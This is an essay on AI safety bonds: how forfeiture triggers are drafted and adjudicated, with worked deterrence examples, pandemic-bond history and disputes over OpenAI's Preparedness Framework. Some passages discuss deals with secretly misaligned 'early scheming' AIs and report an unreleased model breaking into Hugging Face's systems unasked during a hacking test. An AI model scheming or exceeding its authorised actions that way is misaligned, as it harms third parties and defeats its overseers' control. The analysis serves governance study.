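# Who decides that a bonded AI safety commitment has been broken, and what triggers forfeiture

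## What is a safety bond, and why does its force depend on who can call it?

A safety bond is money or another asset that an AI developer puts at risk and loses, in whole or in part, if it breaks a stated safety commitment. Builders have long posted bonds against unfinished work, and mining companies have posted them against unrestored land. Bonds are attractive for AI because developers publish many safety promises, and a bond attaches a financial penalty to breaking one.

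By early December 2026, no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) had publicly posted such a bond. The case for one therefore rests on theory and on experience with forfeitable promises in other fields.

The developer makes the commitment and puts up the asset. It owes the commitment to an obligee, who can demand the asset or choose not to. A holder keeps the asset in the meantime, perhaps a bank or an escrow agent (a neutral holder who releases it only on stated instructions). An adjudicator, which can be a person, panel, agency or court, decides whether the developer broke the commitment. One body can fill two of these roles, as when a regulator is both obligee and adjudicator, but a developer that holds the asset itself has not really posted a bond.

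The developer and the obligee first write down the commitment and the trigger, which is the event or finding that causes forfeiture, and the developer hands the asset to the holder. The holder returns it at the end of the term unless the bond is forfeited. If the obligee suspects a breach, it calls the bond, which means it demands forfeiture. The adjudicator then weighs the evidence and, if it finds that the trigger has been met, tells the holder to pay out. The obligee may waive its claim during this process, and the developer may ask a court to undo the result afterwards. The two possible errors are a missed forfeiture, where the developer breaks the commitment but keeps the asset, and a false forfeiture, where it complies but loses the asset.

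### Bets and hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the basic logic, and its main weakness, using the example of a house sale in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If he merely says he won't go higher, the seller won't believe him, knowing that he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

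If the buyer sticks to $16,000, the third party collects nothing. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. Schelling argues that a contractual commitment usually creates a "transfer cost" and not a "real cost", because the $5,000 goes to a person with whom the others can bargain. He suggests that the buyer could make this harder by betting with so many people that it would be too difficult to bring them all together, or by betting with an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

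Schelling distinguishes commitments to third parties, such as the buyer's bet, from promises to the other party in a bargain, which people need whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. A safety bond is formally a promise, so its recipient, the obligee, can release the person who made it. This is harmless in a private sale, because the person who gives up the protection is the one who needed it. But an AI safety commitment mostly protects people other than the obligee, who can waive a forfeiture and leave the risk with everybody else.

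Schelling mentions hostages only in a footnote, as something people exchanged in an earlier age when they had no other way to make a promise binding. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, used the idea of hostages to analyze ordinary trade. He distinguishes credible threats, which are unilateral attempts to preempt an advantage, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship and support exchange. A bond that a developer posts in return for trust, a contract or a license is a credible commitment.

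The right test of a bond is whether calling it will be in the holder's interest when the time comes. Game theorists call this test subgame perfection. The compiler of a study wiki declined to summarize Williamson on the grounds that nothing else matters, since a hostage is no threat if the holder would not gain by executing it. That seems too quick as a dismissal, because the point of choosing a good hostage is to pass the test. Cash does fairly well, because a holder who may keep the cash usually wants it. The test is harder to pass when the cash goes to someone else, or when the obligee has more to gain from staying on good terms with the developer.

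### The deterrence condition

The argument so far fits in one line of algebra. Let B be the size of the bond and G what the developer would gain from a breach. Let q1 be the chance of forfeiture after a breach, and q0 the chance of forfeiture after compliance. A developer that complies expects to lose q0 × B. A developer that breaches expects G − q1 × B. Complying is at least as good when

(q1 − q0) × B ≥ G.

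This treats the developer as risk-neutral and leaves out everything else that might keep it honest, such as reputation, conscience or the threat of a lawsuit. These can be included as reductions in G.

A bond's deterrent effect is its size, B, multiplied by the gap between q1, the probability that a cheat forfeits it, and q0, the probability that an honest developer does. If the adjudicator is no more likely to order forfeiture from a cheat than from an honest developer, a bond of any size deters nothing. An honest developer that posts the bond bears an expected cost of q0 × B, and if that cost is too high, it will sensibly refuse to post. The gap also determines how much outsiders can learn from a developer's decision to post. The more q1 exceeds q0, the cheaper the bond is for a developer that means to comply than for one that means to cheat, and if the two are equal, it costs both the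 same.

In an invented example, a developer posts a $2 billion bond on its promise not to internally run models above a defined level of cyber capability unless listed safeguards are in place. Breaking the promise would gain it $500 million, perhaps by letting it use a new model for its own research some months early. The bond is four times that gain, so it seems large enough to deter a breach.

The developer loses the money after a breach, though, only if five things happen. The table gives each a made-up probability, assuming the earlier steps succeeded for the obligee. The last column shows the largest gain from a breach that the bond would still outweigh if that step became certain and nothing else changed.

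| Step after a breach | Chance | Gain deterred if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence reaches the adjudicator | 0.8 | $606 million |
| The wording covers the act | 0.7 | $706 million |
| The adjudicator finds breach | 0.8 | $606 million |
| Nobody waives the forfeiture | 0.7 | $706 million |
| A court lets the forfeiture stand | 0.9 | $527 million |

Multiplying these numbers gives a q1 of about 0.28, even though none of them looks terrible alone. If q0 is 0.05, the bond deters only breaches worth less than about 0.232 × $2 billion, or $464 million. This breach is worth $500 million, so the developer breaks its promise.

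Raising the bond to about $2.15 billion would be just enough to fix this, but it would also raise an honest developer's expected loss from $100 million to $108 million. The parties could instead keep the bond the same size and reduce the chance of a waiver from 30% to 25%, through legal changes that may look minor. The bond would then deter a breach worth up to about $505 million, at no extra cost to an honest developer.

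The example probably overstates how well the bond works, for two reasons. First, a developer that is thinking of cheating will prefer a breach that leaves few records and falls in a gap in the wording, so its chance of getting caught is lower than average. Second, the table holds q0 fixed while q1 improves, but broader wording that catches more cheats probably catches more honest developers too.

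Schelling's third party matters again at the fourth step, when the adjudicator has found a breach and only the court remains. The developer now expects to lose 0.9 × $2 billion, or $1.8 billion, and would pay up to that amount for a waiver. If the obligee keeps forfeited money, it expects to receive the same $1.8 billion and has no reason to settle for much less. If the money goes to a charity or a treasury, the obligee loses none of its own money by waiving, so a future contract or some goodwill may be enough to persuade it. But an obligee that keeps the money also has a reason to allege breaches that never happened, which raises q0. Two bonds with the same wording and the same $2 billion can therefore differ considerably in force, depending on who may call them and what that party gets for doing so.

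### A model in which the punisher is never wrong

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled whether sanctioned promises would help in an AI race. Pairs of developers race towards a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which is slow and costs something, or unsafely, which is fast and free but risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's benefits. Developers copy the strategies with the highest payoffs, so these spread.

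Whether society should prefer safe work depends on the probability of disaster. If unsafe work goes one and a half times as fast as safe work, taking the risk is better for everyone when that probability is below about 0.33. Above about 0.78, developers choose safety by themselves. Between those values there is a dilemma, because safety would be better collectively but unsafe work spreads.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree beforehand to work safely. A developer that breaks the agreement is slowed down, either by its rival, which also slows itself, or by an outside institution. A developer that never agreed faces no punishment. In the low-risk zone, developers that openly declined to commit and took risks did best, which is the desirable outcome there. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that committed, kept their word and punished cheats did best. Punishing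 all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised safety, did worse because it suppressed useful risk-taking when the danger was low and punishment was effective but slowed the punisher little. Cheats persisted where punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, though a weaker penalty had less effect in the dilemma zone.

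This is decent support for letting developers choose whether to bind themselves and then holding them to it, but much weaker support for any actual bond. The sanction is lost speed, not money, and the punisher always knows who cheated, so q1 is 1 and q0 is 0. Han and colleagues remark that legal contracts can ensure compliance with such agreements without the heavy legal infrastructure that some other proposals need, but they assume away most of the problem when q1 is 0.28.

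### The nearest things to a bond

Many AI safety promises have no collateral behind them. The White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading companies in 2023, and after a summit in Seoul the following year, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will watch for and the safeguards those call for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the twelve frameworks commit each company to, and notes that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies to account. Many such promises roughly follow the form that a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they aren't. The promise in the $2 billion example does too. It would not be hard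 to make a company forfeit money if the mitigations are missing, but it is hard to find someone to rule on whether the model has the capability.

Some promises are enforceable to a degree. A developer that violates SB 53, California's frontier AI law, could face millions of dollars in fines, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, but developers deposit nothing in advance. OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). Those concessions have an obligee with public authority, but no known bond backs them.

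Other proposals put money at risk in ways that only loosely resemble a safety bond. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) calls for a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents, with the developers' own money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money when a defined disaster occurs, whether or not anyone broke a promise. Another proposal would hold philanthropic grants for safety research in escrow until hardware records prove that a lab is doing the work, so the lab could miss out on a grant but would not forfeit its own money.

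In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), AI agents rather than developers post the bonds. An agent would deposit computing resources and forfeit them if it violated a contract, or its pay would be held in escrow until someone had verified the work. The paper's formal results hold for any enforcement mechanism that faithfully applies the rules, and the paper leaves the design of that mechanism to future work. Deferring the design is reasonable, but the design determines who can call a bond.

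In the most instructive related arrangement, the developer makes a promise to its own AI. Some researchers hope to strike deals in which AI systems that may be secretly misaligned behave safely and usefully now and receive compensation later. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue if the developer doesn't pay. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) offers a workaround that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each of them agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay each of them if the AI complies and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI to spend the payment as it asks. No court would enforce this promise to the AI, but if the developer refuses to pay, the trusted person can sue the developer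 and would then spend any settlement as the AI wishes.

Under Weil's idea, money changes hands when the AI behaves well, whereas under a safety bond it changes hands when the developer behaves badly. Both address the same problem. The beneficiary of the promise can't call it, so someone else must hold that right, and the promise's force depends on that person. The general public is in much the same position with a developer's safety commitments.

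Nardo leaves open how anyone would verify that the AI had complied. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that the developer donate to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had cooperated. Waiting could make the verdict much more accurate, but the AI would have to trust that the escrow would survive until then.

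Readers of Nardo's post raised the more basic objection that a developer controls what its AI sees and could fake the contract. Nardo admitted to having no clever solution. Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, treats this as the key bottleneck and proposes a range of mechanisms, including escrow and contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain, but concedes that it is unclear how well they would resist tampering. Nardo had already come to a different view, writing in a reply under the original post that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

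## Should the trigger be a measurable fact or a judgment?

In the $2 billion example, how the parties draft the trigger affects both the chance that its wording covers the developer's act and the chance that the adjudicator then finds a breach. They can tie forfeiture to a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the developer filed a report by March 1, or to a judgment, such as whether its safeguards were adequate. Factual triggers are easy to apply, but a developer can often get around them. That is harder to do with a judgment standard, though nobody knows quite what such a standard requires until someone rules on it.

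### What the parties know and what they can prove

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider at an acceptable cost. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in a 1992 article on renegotiation, credited the distinction to a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. Hart has illustrated it with one of his own books, in a passage quoted in Scott and Triantis's *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Anyone could read the book and judge its quality, but in a dispute neither Hart nor his publisher, Oxford University Press, could easily have proved whether it met an agreed standard, so his royalties depended on sales instead.

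Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, explains why the gap matters with the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Purity is hard to define in advance because coal can contain many impurities. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. Both sides can see the problem, but the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal, and it can charge a high price for switching. Grossman and Hart concluded that what matters is who has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out. The plant could have secured that right by buying the mine.

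A safety bond has the same gap, but an obligee can't normally buy the developer. The developer decides whatever the trigger leaves out, unless the parties have given an adjudicator that power. The obligee is also worse off than the power plant, because the plant knows what is in its coal, while perhaps only the developer's staff know how hard they tried to find a model's dangerous abilities.

One solution is to use a verifiable stand-in for what matters, as Hart did with his royalties. In a study of venture capital that Hart cites, Kaplan and Strömberg found that start-up contracts often give investors more control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. With that kind of trigger, investors can gain control without anyone having to prove that the founder managed the company badly.

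Some theorists doubt the foundations of this work. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, pointed out that most papers in the field don't derive the simple contracts they study, and justify them only by appealing to the costs of foreseeing events, writing them into a contract and enforcing it. This is a fair complaint about the models, but it matters less to someone drafting a safety bond, who faces all of those costs.

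### Paying for precision now or later

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as largely one of timing, since a rule's content is set before people act and a standard's afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because each person who plans around one, and each judge who applies one, has to figure out what it requires.

Suppose a good test for dangerous cyber capability costs $5 million to develop, and arguing over the word "dangerous" costs $1 million per dispute. The test pays for itself at the fifth dispute. A single bond may never produce five disputes, which favors the vague word. But the developer has to consult the clause whenever it trains a new model, and several developers could share one test, so counting only disputes probably understates the value of a precise test. Kaplow also separates this choice from the choice between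 simple and complex laws, since rules and standards can each be simple or complex.

Kaplow wrote about laws, and Scott and Triantis apply similar reasoning to contracts. In a database of about 25,000 contracts, 17% contained a "best efforts" term and more than half contained the word "reasonable", although many economists had predicted that parties would avoid terms that a court can't verify. Scott and Triantis explain this by pointing out that a court doesn't observe even the width of a widget directly. It hears evidence from two self-interested sides about proxies, which are facts that stand in for the thing in dispute. The parties can choose the proxy themselves when they sign by using a precise term, or leave the choice to the court by using a vague one.

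In one of their cases, the Falstaff brewery had bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge used the sales of two comparable brewers as a benchmark. The parties had to argue over this benchmark in court, but the vague wording would have saved them that expense if they had stayed on good terms or settled.

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect either. Scott and Triantis imagine a seller who can save $200 by giving a widget an ordinary finish when the contract calls for a premium one. A seller who cheats has a 75% chance of having to pay $400 in damages. The seller will do the work properly as long as an honest seller's chance of paying is below 25%. At 25%, cheating would add (0.75 − 0.25) × $400 = $200 to the expected damages, which is the same amount it saves. The deterrence condition for a safety bond is the same, but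 with larger numbers. A vague trigger can therefore deter cheating if the adjudicator is reasonably good at telling cheats from honest developers.

Vague triggers may work less well in a safety bond. Scott and Triantis assume that both sides are equally well informed when they sign, but a developer usually knows far more about its models than the obligee does. They also note that a court's hindsight helps only if the uncertainty clears up before the promisor has to act. A developer may have to choose its safeguards before anyone knows what a model can do, and an adjudicator who looks back after an accident may think the right choice was obvious.

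This raises the risk of false forfeiture, and an honest developer may respond by spending more on safeguards than the contract requires. Two merchants in a commercial contract would regard the extra spending as waste, but with a safety bond some of it would benefit the public.

### Six kinds of trigger

Scott and Triantis sort triggers into three levels: a particular piece of evidence, such as a signed document; a specific event, such as the delivery of a ten-pound widget; and a vague term, such as "merchantable". Safety commitments need more levels than these. In the invented examples below, weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

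| Trigger | Example of a breach | Cost of proof | How a developer could game it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated document | No safety report by the release date | Almost nothing | Publish an empty report on time | Whether the report is true |
| Completed process | Internal use before a 30-day red-team exercise ends | Low, if good logs exist | Hire a lenient team or limit its access | What the team found |
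| Test score | Use of a model that scores over 60% on set hacking tasks, without listed safeguards | Moderate, since someone must run the test | Submit a weakened version | Skills outside the test |
| Physical event | A copy of the weights appears outside the company | Low if the copy is public, high if the thief is discreet | Hide the theft | Recklessness that ends well |
| Expert opinion | Use of a model that a panel considers able to run a cyberattack alone | High, since the panel needs time and access | Influence who sits on the panel and what it sees | Matters outside the panel's brief |
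| "Reasonable" standard | Failure to take reasonable precautions | Usually the highest | Argue afterwards for a convenient reading | Little, but it gives little guidance |

A bank clerk could apply the dated-document trigger, and an adjudicator with no technical training could probably apply the completed-process trigger, but neither reveals much about whether a model is safe. A bond that pays on a physical event alone penalizes bad outcomes more than broken promises, because a careful developer can suffer a theft and a reckless one can avoid it by luck.

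The 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments describes problems with using test scores as the trigger, though they look like the natural compromise. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, then see who succeeded, but nobody could safely run it. Researchers could instead have participants do laboratory work on a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. They could also ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is cheap, but answering them is much easier than the real task.

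A poor result on an easy test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous. A good result is much weaker evidence that it is, because the model may have memorized similar questions. That uncertainty is tolerable if a high score only obliges the developer to install safeguards, but much less so if the score alone makes it forfeit $2 billion. Low scores can mislead too, because a model may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools. A developer with a bond at stake has a strong incentive not to look for these improvements, so a test-score trigger has to specify how hard testers must try to raise the score.

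### A measured trigger in a real emergency

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are a useful example of a measured trigger under pressure. The Bank sold $320 million of the bonds in 2017, at premiums of 11.5% or 6.9% depending on how much risk the investor took, according to Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?* If an outbreak met certain criteria, investors would lose money, which would go to poor countries. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) describes a 386-page prospectus and a separate cash fund for outbreaks that didn't meet the criteria.

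The bonds couldn't pay until 12 weeks had passed. After that, the outbreak had to meet tests of size, spread and growth. The calculation agent worked out the growth rate from two weeks of data from developing countries. The 12 weeks ended on March 23, 2020. A week later there were more than 735,000 cases of Covid-19 and nearly 35,000 deaths, as Euromoney's *Coronavirus* noted, and the bonds still hadn't paid.

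The outbreak met the last condition on March 31, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. AIR Worldwide, the independent calculation agent, reported this on April 17 (World Bank, 2020). Ten days later, the facility's steering body allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries (World Bank, *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More Than 60 Low-Income Countries*, 2020).

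The whole process took 118 days, counting from December 31, 2019. The compulsory wait took 83 of them, or about 70%. Meeting the other conditions took 8 more, AIR's report another 17, and the allocation the last 10. Most of the delay therefore came from the trigger's wording, and relatively little from deciding whether the facts fitted it.

The bonds had critics well before Covid-19. Some of them failed to pay during the 2018 Ebola epidemic (Profit, *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries*, 2020). Jonas's *Pandemic bonds* (2019) called them "designed to fail in Ebola" and argued that stronger human and veterinary health systems would do more good. When the money finally came, Jonas told Independent Australia that early action is the core principle of controlling an outbreak (*Pandemic bonds squander global health funds for COVID-19*). The World Bank Independent Evaluation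 Group similarly found the facility's funding "small and not rapid" (*The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*).

GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* came closest to a defense. ILS are insurance-linked securities, the broader category that includes these bonds. The article concedes that the design was bad, since this was exactly the sort of outbreak that should have triggered a payment, but defends the use of such instruments on practical grounds.

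Delay would do less harm in a safety bond, whose main purpose is to deter a breach rather than pay for an emergency response. The influence of interested parties on the trigger's wording is more worrying. Jonas, quoted in GlobalCapital, argued that the Bank had to make payouts less likely to attract investors. A developer that negotiates its own trigger also wants to make forfeiture less likely.

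### Bonds that pay on harm

AI catastrophe bonds raise this problem too. AI Frontiers compares a trigger that waits for a court to award damages with one based on a measured event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources. The court trigger would probably be accurate but slow. The measured event would be faster, but someone has to work out which measurements reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on total losses across the industry avoids arguments over which company was to blame, but weakens each company's reason to be careful. As a compromise, the article suggests moving money into escrow when a measured failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

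The article estimates that the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover if five developers each paid about $10 million a year. Because investors would bear the loss, the proposal gives developers a reason to be careful by tying their annual payments to an independent index of their safety practices. Judgment is still needed to compile the index, though not to decide whether the trigger has been met.

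Another 2026 proposal, for "AI risk bonds", contains no list of payout events. The argument is that if developers can't foresee everything their systems will do, no regulator or scholar can write a credible list for them. Each developer would define its own trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if the definition was too narrow or too lenient.

That last step looks wrong. A narrow trigger makes the bond safer for investors, so they should accept a lower return. In the proposal's own mathematical model, investors buy only if the threshold for a payout is extreme enough. Auditors could give weak triggers poor ratings, as the proposal suggests, but an investor who understood the bond would have good reason to ignore them. The pandemic bonds suggest that investors' preferences lead to triggers that are too narrow.

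A safety bond has no outside investors to satisfy, and it can penalize a broken promise before anyone gets hurt. But its drafters have to define the promise, which is often harder than defining a disaster.

### What precise triggers miss

Precise triggers become outdated. Gulf Oil once agreed to sell jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines at a price tied to the published price of one type of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, the published price stopped tracking the market because of government regulation, and the court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have avoided this by adding "any other appropriate index". A test of an AI's hacking skill would probably become outdated faster than an oil price, especially if its answers leaked into training data.

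Precise triggers also invite evasion. Baseball produces many statistics, but teams rarely pay players by the home run, because players might then swing for home runs when the team needs something else. Bonuses for making the All-Star team are more common, since they depend on someone's overall judgment. Scott and Triantis add that a seller who must deliver a widget of a certain weight might find it cheaper to buy a biased scale than to make a heavier widget. If a court could choose among many measures, the seller wouldn't know which one to fake and might find it easier to make a good widget.

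With a vague trigger, a developer might cut corners and then propose whichever measure makes it look good. Scott and Triantis reply that the other side can also propose measures, and that there is no general reason for the promisor to win more often. That seems too optimistic for AI, where the developer controls most of the data needed to construct a measure. A vague trigger is much more attractive if the obligee or the adjudicator can access the same data.

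Commercial lenders use both measurable facts and judgments as triggers. A typical loan agreement lets the lender demand early repayment if the borrower misses a payment, lets its insurance lapse or takes on certain new debts. Many also allow this if the lender believes in good faith that repayment is in doubt. The specific terms handle predictable cases with little effort. They also narrow the general term, because courts tend to read a general phrase beside a list as covering only similar things. For example, an appeals court held that keeping a dog was not "good cause" for ending a lease that listed causes such as unpaid rent and serious damage. Drafters who want a broader reading can write "including but not limited to".

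### Redrafting the cyber promise

An early draft of the promise in the $2 billion example might read, "The developer will not internally run a model with dangerous cyber capabilities unless adequate safeguards are in place." Developers and their critics already argue over language like this. The draft gives no way to measure "dangerous" and no list of "adequate" safeguards, and a developer could claim that a month of use by its own researchers was only a trial.

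A better version might go as follows:

1. A covered model is any model that scores 60% or more on the Cyber Test, either alone or with the tools that the developer's staff use with it. Running a model means using it for anything except safety tests on an isolated network.
2. An outside tester runs the Cyber Test before the developer first runs a model, and every three months while the model remains in use. The tester keeps the tasks secret, tries at least five setups, including further training, and records the best score.
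3. A model without a valid score from the past three months counts as covered. If the Cyber Test stops being a useful measure, the tester chooses the closest available replacement.
4. The developer forfeits the bond if it runs a covered model without all the safeguards in the attached list.
5. The adjudicator may also order forfeiture if the developer took a step mainly to avoid these terms, including but not limited to withholding tools from the tester or dividing a model into parts.

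The default in the third term matters most because it means a developer gains nothing by skipping the test. Without it, a developer that feared a high score could skip the test, and the obligee would have to prove what the score would have been. The replacement provision deals with the Eastern Air Lines problem, though it also gives the tester considerable power. The fifth term calls for a judgment, but a fairly narrow one, since the adjudicator only has to decide why the developer took a particular step, not how safe an AI company ought to be.

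The tester may still miss a dangerous skill despite trying hard, and the listed safeguards may be useless against a new kind of model. A broader fifth term would catch more of these cases, but it would bring back the uncertainty that the redraft was meant to remove.

Suppose the new wording raises the chance that the trigger covers the act from 0.7 to 0.8, and the chance that the adjudicator finds a breach from 0.8 to 0.9. The probability of forfeiture after a breach, q1, then rises from about 0.28 to 0.36. If q0, the probability of forfeiture for an honest developer, stays at 0.05, the bond now deters breaches worth up to about $626 million, which is more than the $500 million at stake.

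But q0 may rise above 0.05. An honest developer can wait for a model's first score before using it, but if a quarterly retest is late, a model already in use immediately becomes covered. If q0 doubled to 0.10, the bond would deter only breaches worth up to $526 million, and if q0 rose to a little over 0.11, the bond would no longer deter the breach considered here. The parties could excuse delays that aren't the developer's fault, but then someone would have to decide whose fault each delay was.

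## What happens now when outsiders say a developer broke its own framework?

Published safety frameworks are worded much more loosely than the redrafted cyber promise, and outsiders have already accused several developers of breaking theirs. No bond was at stake in these disputes, but they show roughly how a bond would work if its trigger were simply "the developer breaks its safety framework".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

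OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, and calls for certain safeguards at each. In February 2026 the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wasn't sure the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for High.

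When a model reaches High cyber ability, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

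The disagreement is over how to read two columns of a table. The column that lists the required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only in the next column, which explains how a model that evaded OpenAI's controls could do harm. The critics read the safeguards column as the rule and the risk column as only the reason for it. OpenAI reads the risk column as limiting the rule, because a model that can't act alone for long doesn't pose the risk.

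In the system card, OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Nolan reported. The AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own tracking of the companies.

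An appendix to the framework lists several ways for OpenAI to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, and one is to show that the model lacks autonomy. That favors the critics, since OpenAI would hardly need to show this if a lack of autonomy meant that no safeguards were required. A separate table, on abilities that OpenAI is still researching, lists a misalignment report as a response to long-range autonomy in models at High or above. That gives OpenAI's reading some support, but the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

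A neutral adjudicator could have settled the meaning of the disputed wording from the documents alone, probably within days. If it had sided with the critics, OpenAI would have had little left to dispute, because it had already written that its monitoring of internal use wasn't adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. It could still have argued that its internal use wasn't "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define.

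If the adjudicator had sided with OpenAI, it would have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the system card contains evidence both ways. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still making new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI's own hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for the ability and had relied on proxies. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result.

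In practice, OpenAI itself decided that it hadn't broken its framework. The Midas Project objected that the company should at least have clarified the rule before releasing the model, not in the document released with it. The California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Hugging Face, Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical, the framework's higher level, for cybersecurity by passing either of two tests. It passes the zero-day test if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It passes the novel-attack test if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy against a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish. If it passes either, OpenAI must "halt further development" until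 it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the framework's High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and its Critical one apparently "extremely high". In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the model's hacking skills. California has since sued over the incident.

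The argument that this model was already Critical relies mainly on the novel-attack test. The model had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Whether this met the test depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was "novel". The framework doesn't define either word, though it gives examples of novel operations, such as new ways of controlling a hacked machine.

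OpenAI never publicly put the model at Critical. The first model to get that label was Astra, which OpenAI said had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's assessment of the earlier model deserves some suspicion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A panel of security experts with the full logs could probably have ruled on the model's level, but they would have had to supply their own definition of "hardened".

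The dispute then became tangled up with Astra, which OpenAI was still developing.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
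| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development, and it stopped a lot of work, but not all of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. It also describes new monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some Astra training and testing that met the new security requirements continued.

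On a strict reading, that wasn't enough, and OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7 and resumed only once it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. In February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model was High, and the same caution would have made Astra Critical from the first announcement. On a lenient reading, the phrase "cannot rule out" in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is not a finding that the model has reached the threshold. The duty to halt then began only on September 1, after OpenAI had decided that its new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI could also argue that it had specified the safeguards when it listed them in August, since the framework doesn't require it to publish a standard or have anyone else approve one.

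An adjudicator with access to OpenAI's records could have established exactly which work stopped and when, but would have found it far harder to establish when the work was supposed to stop.

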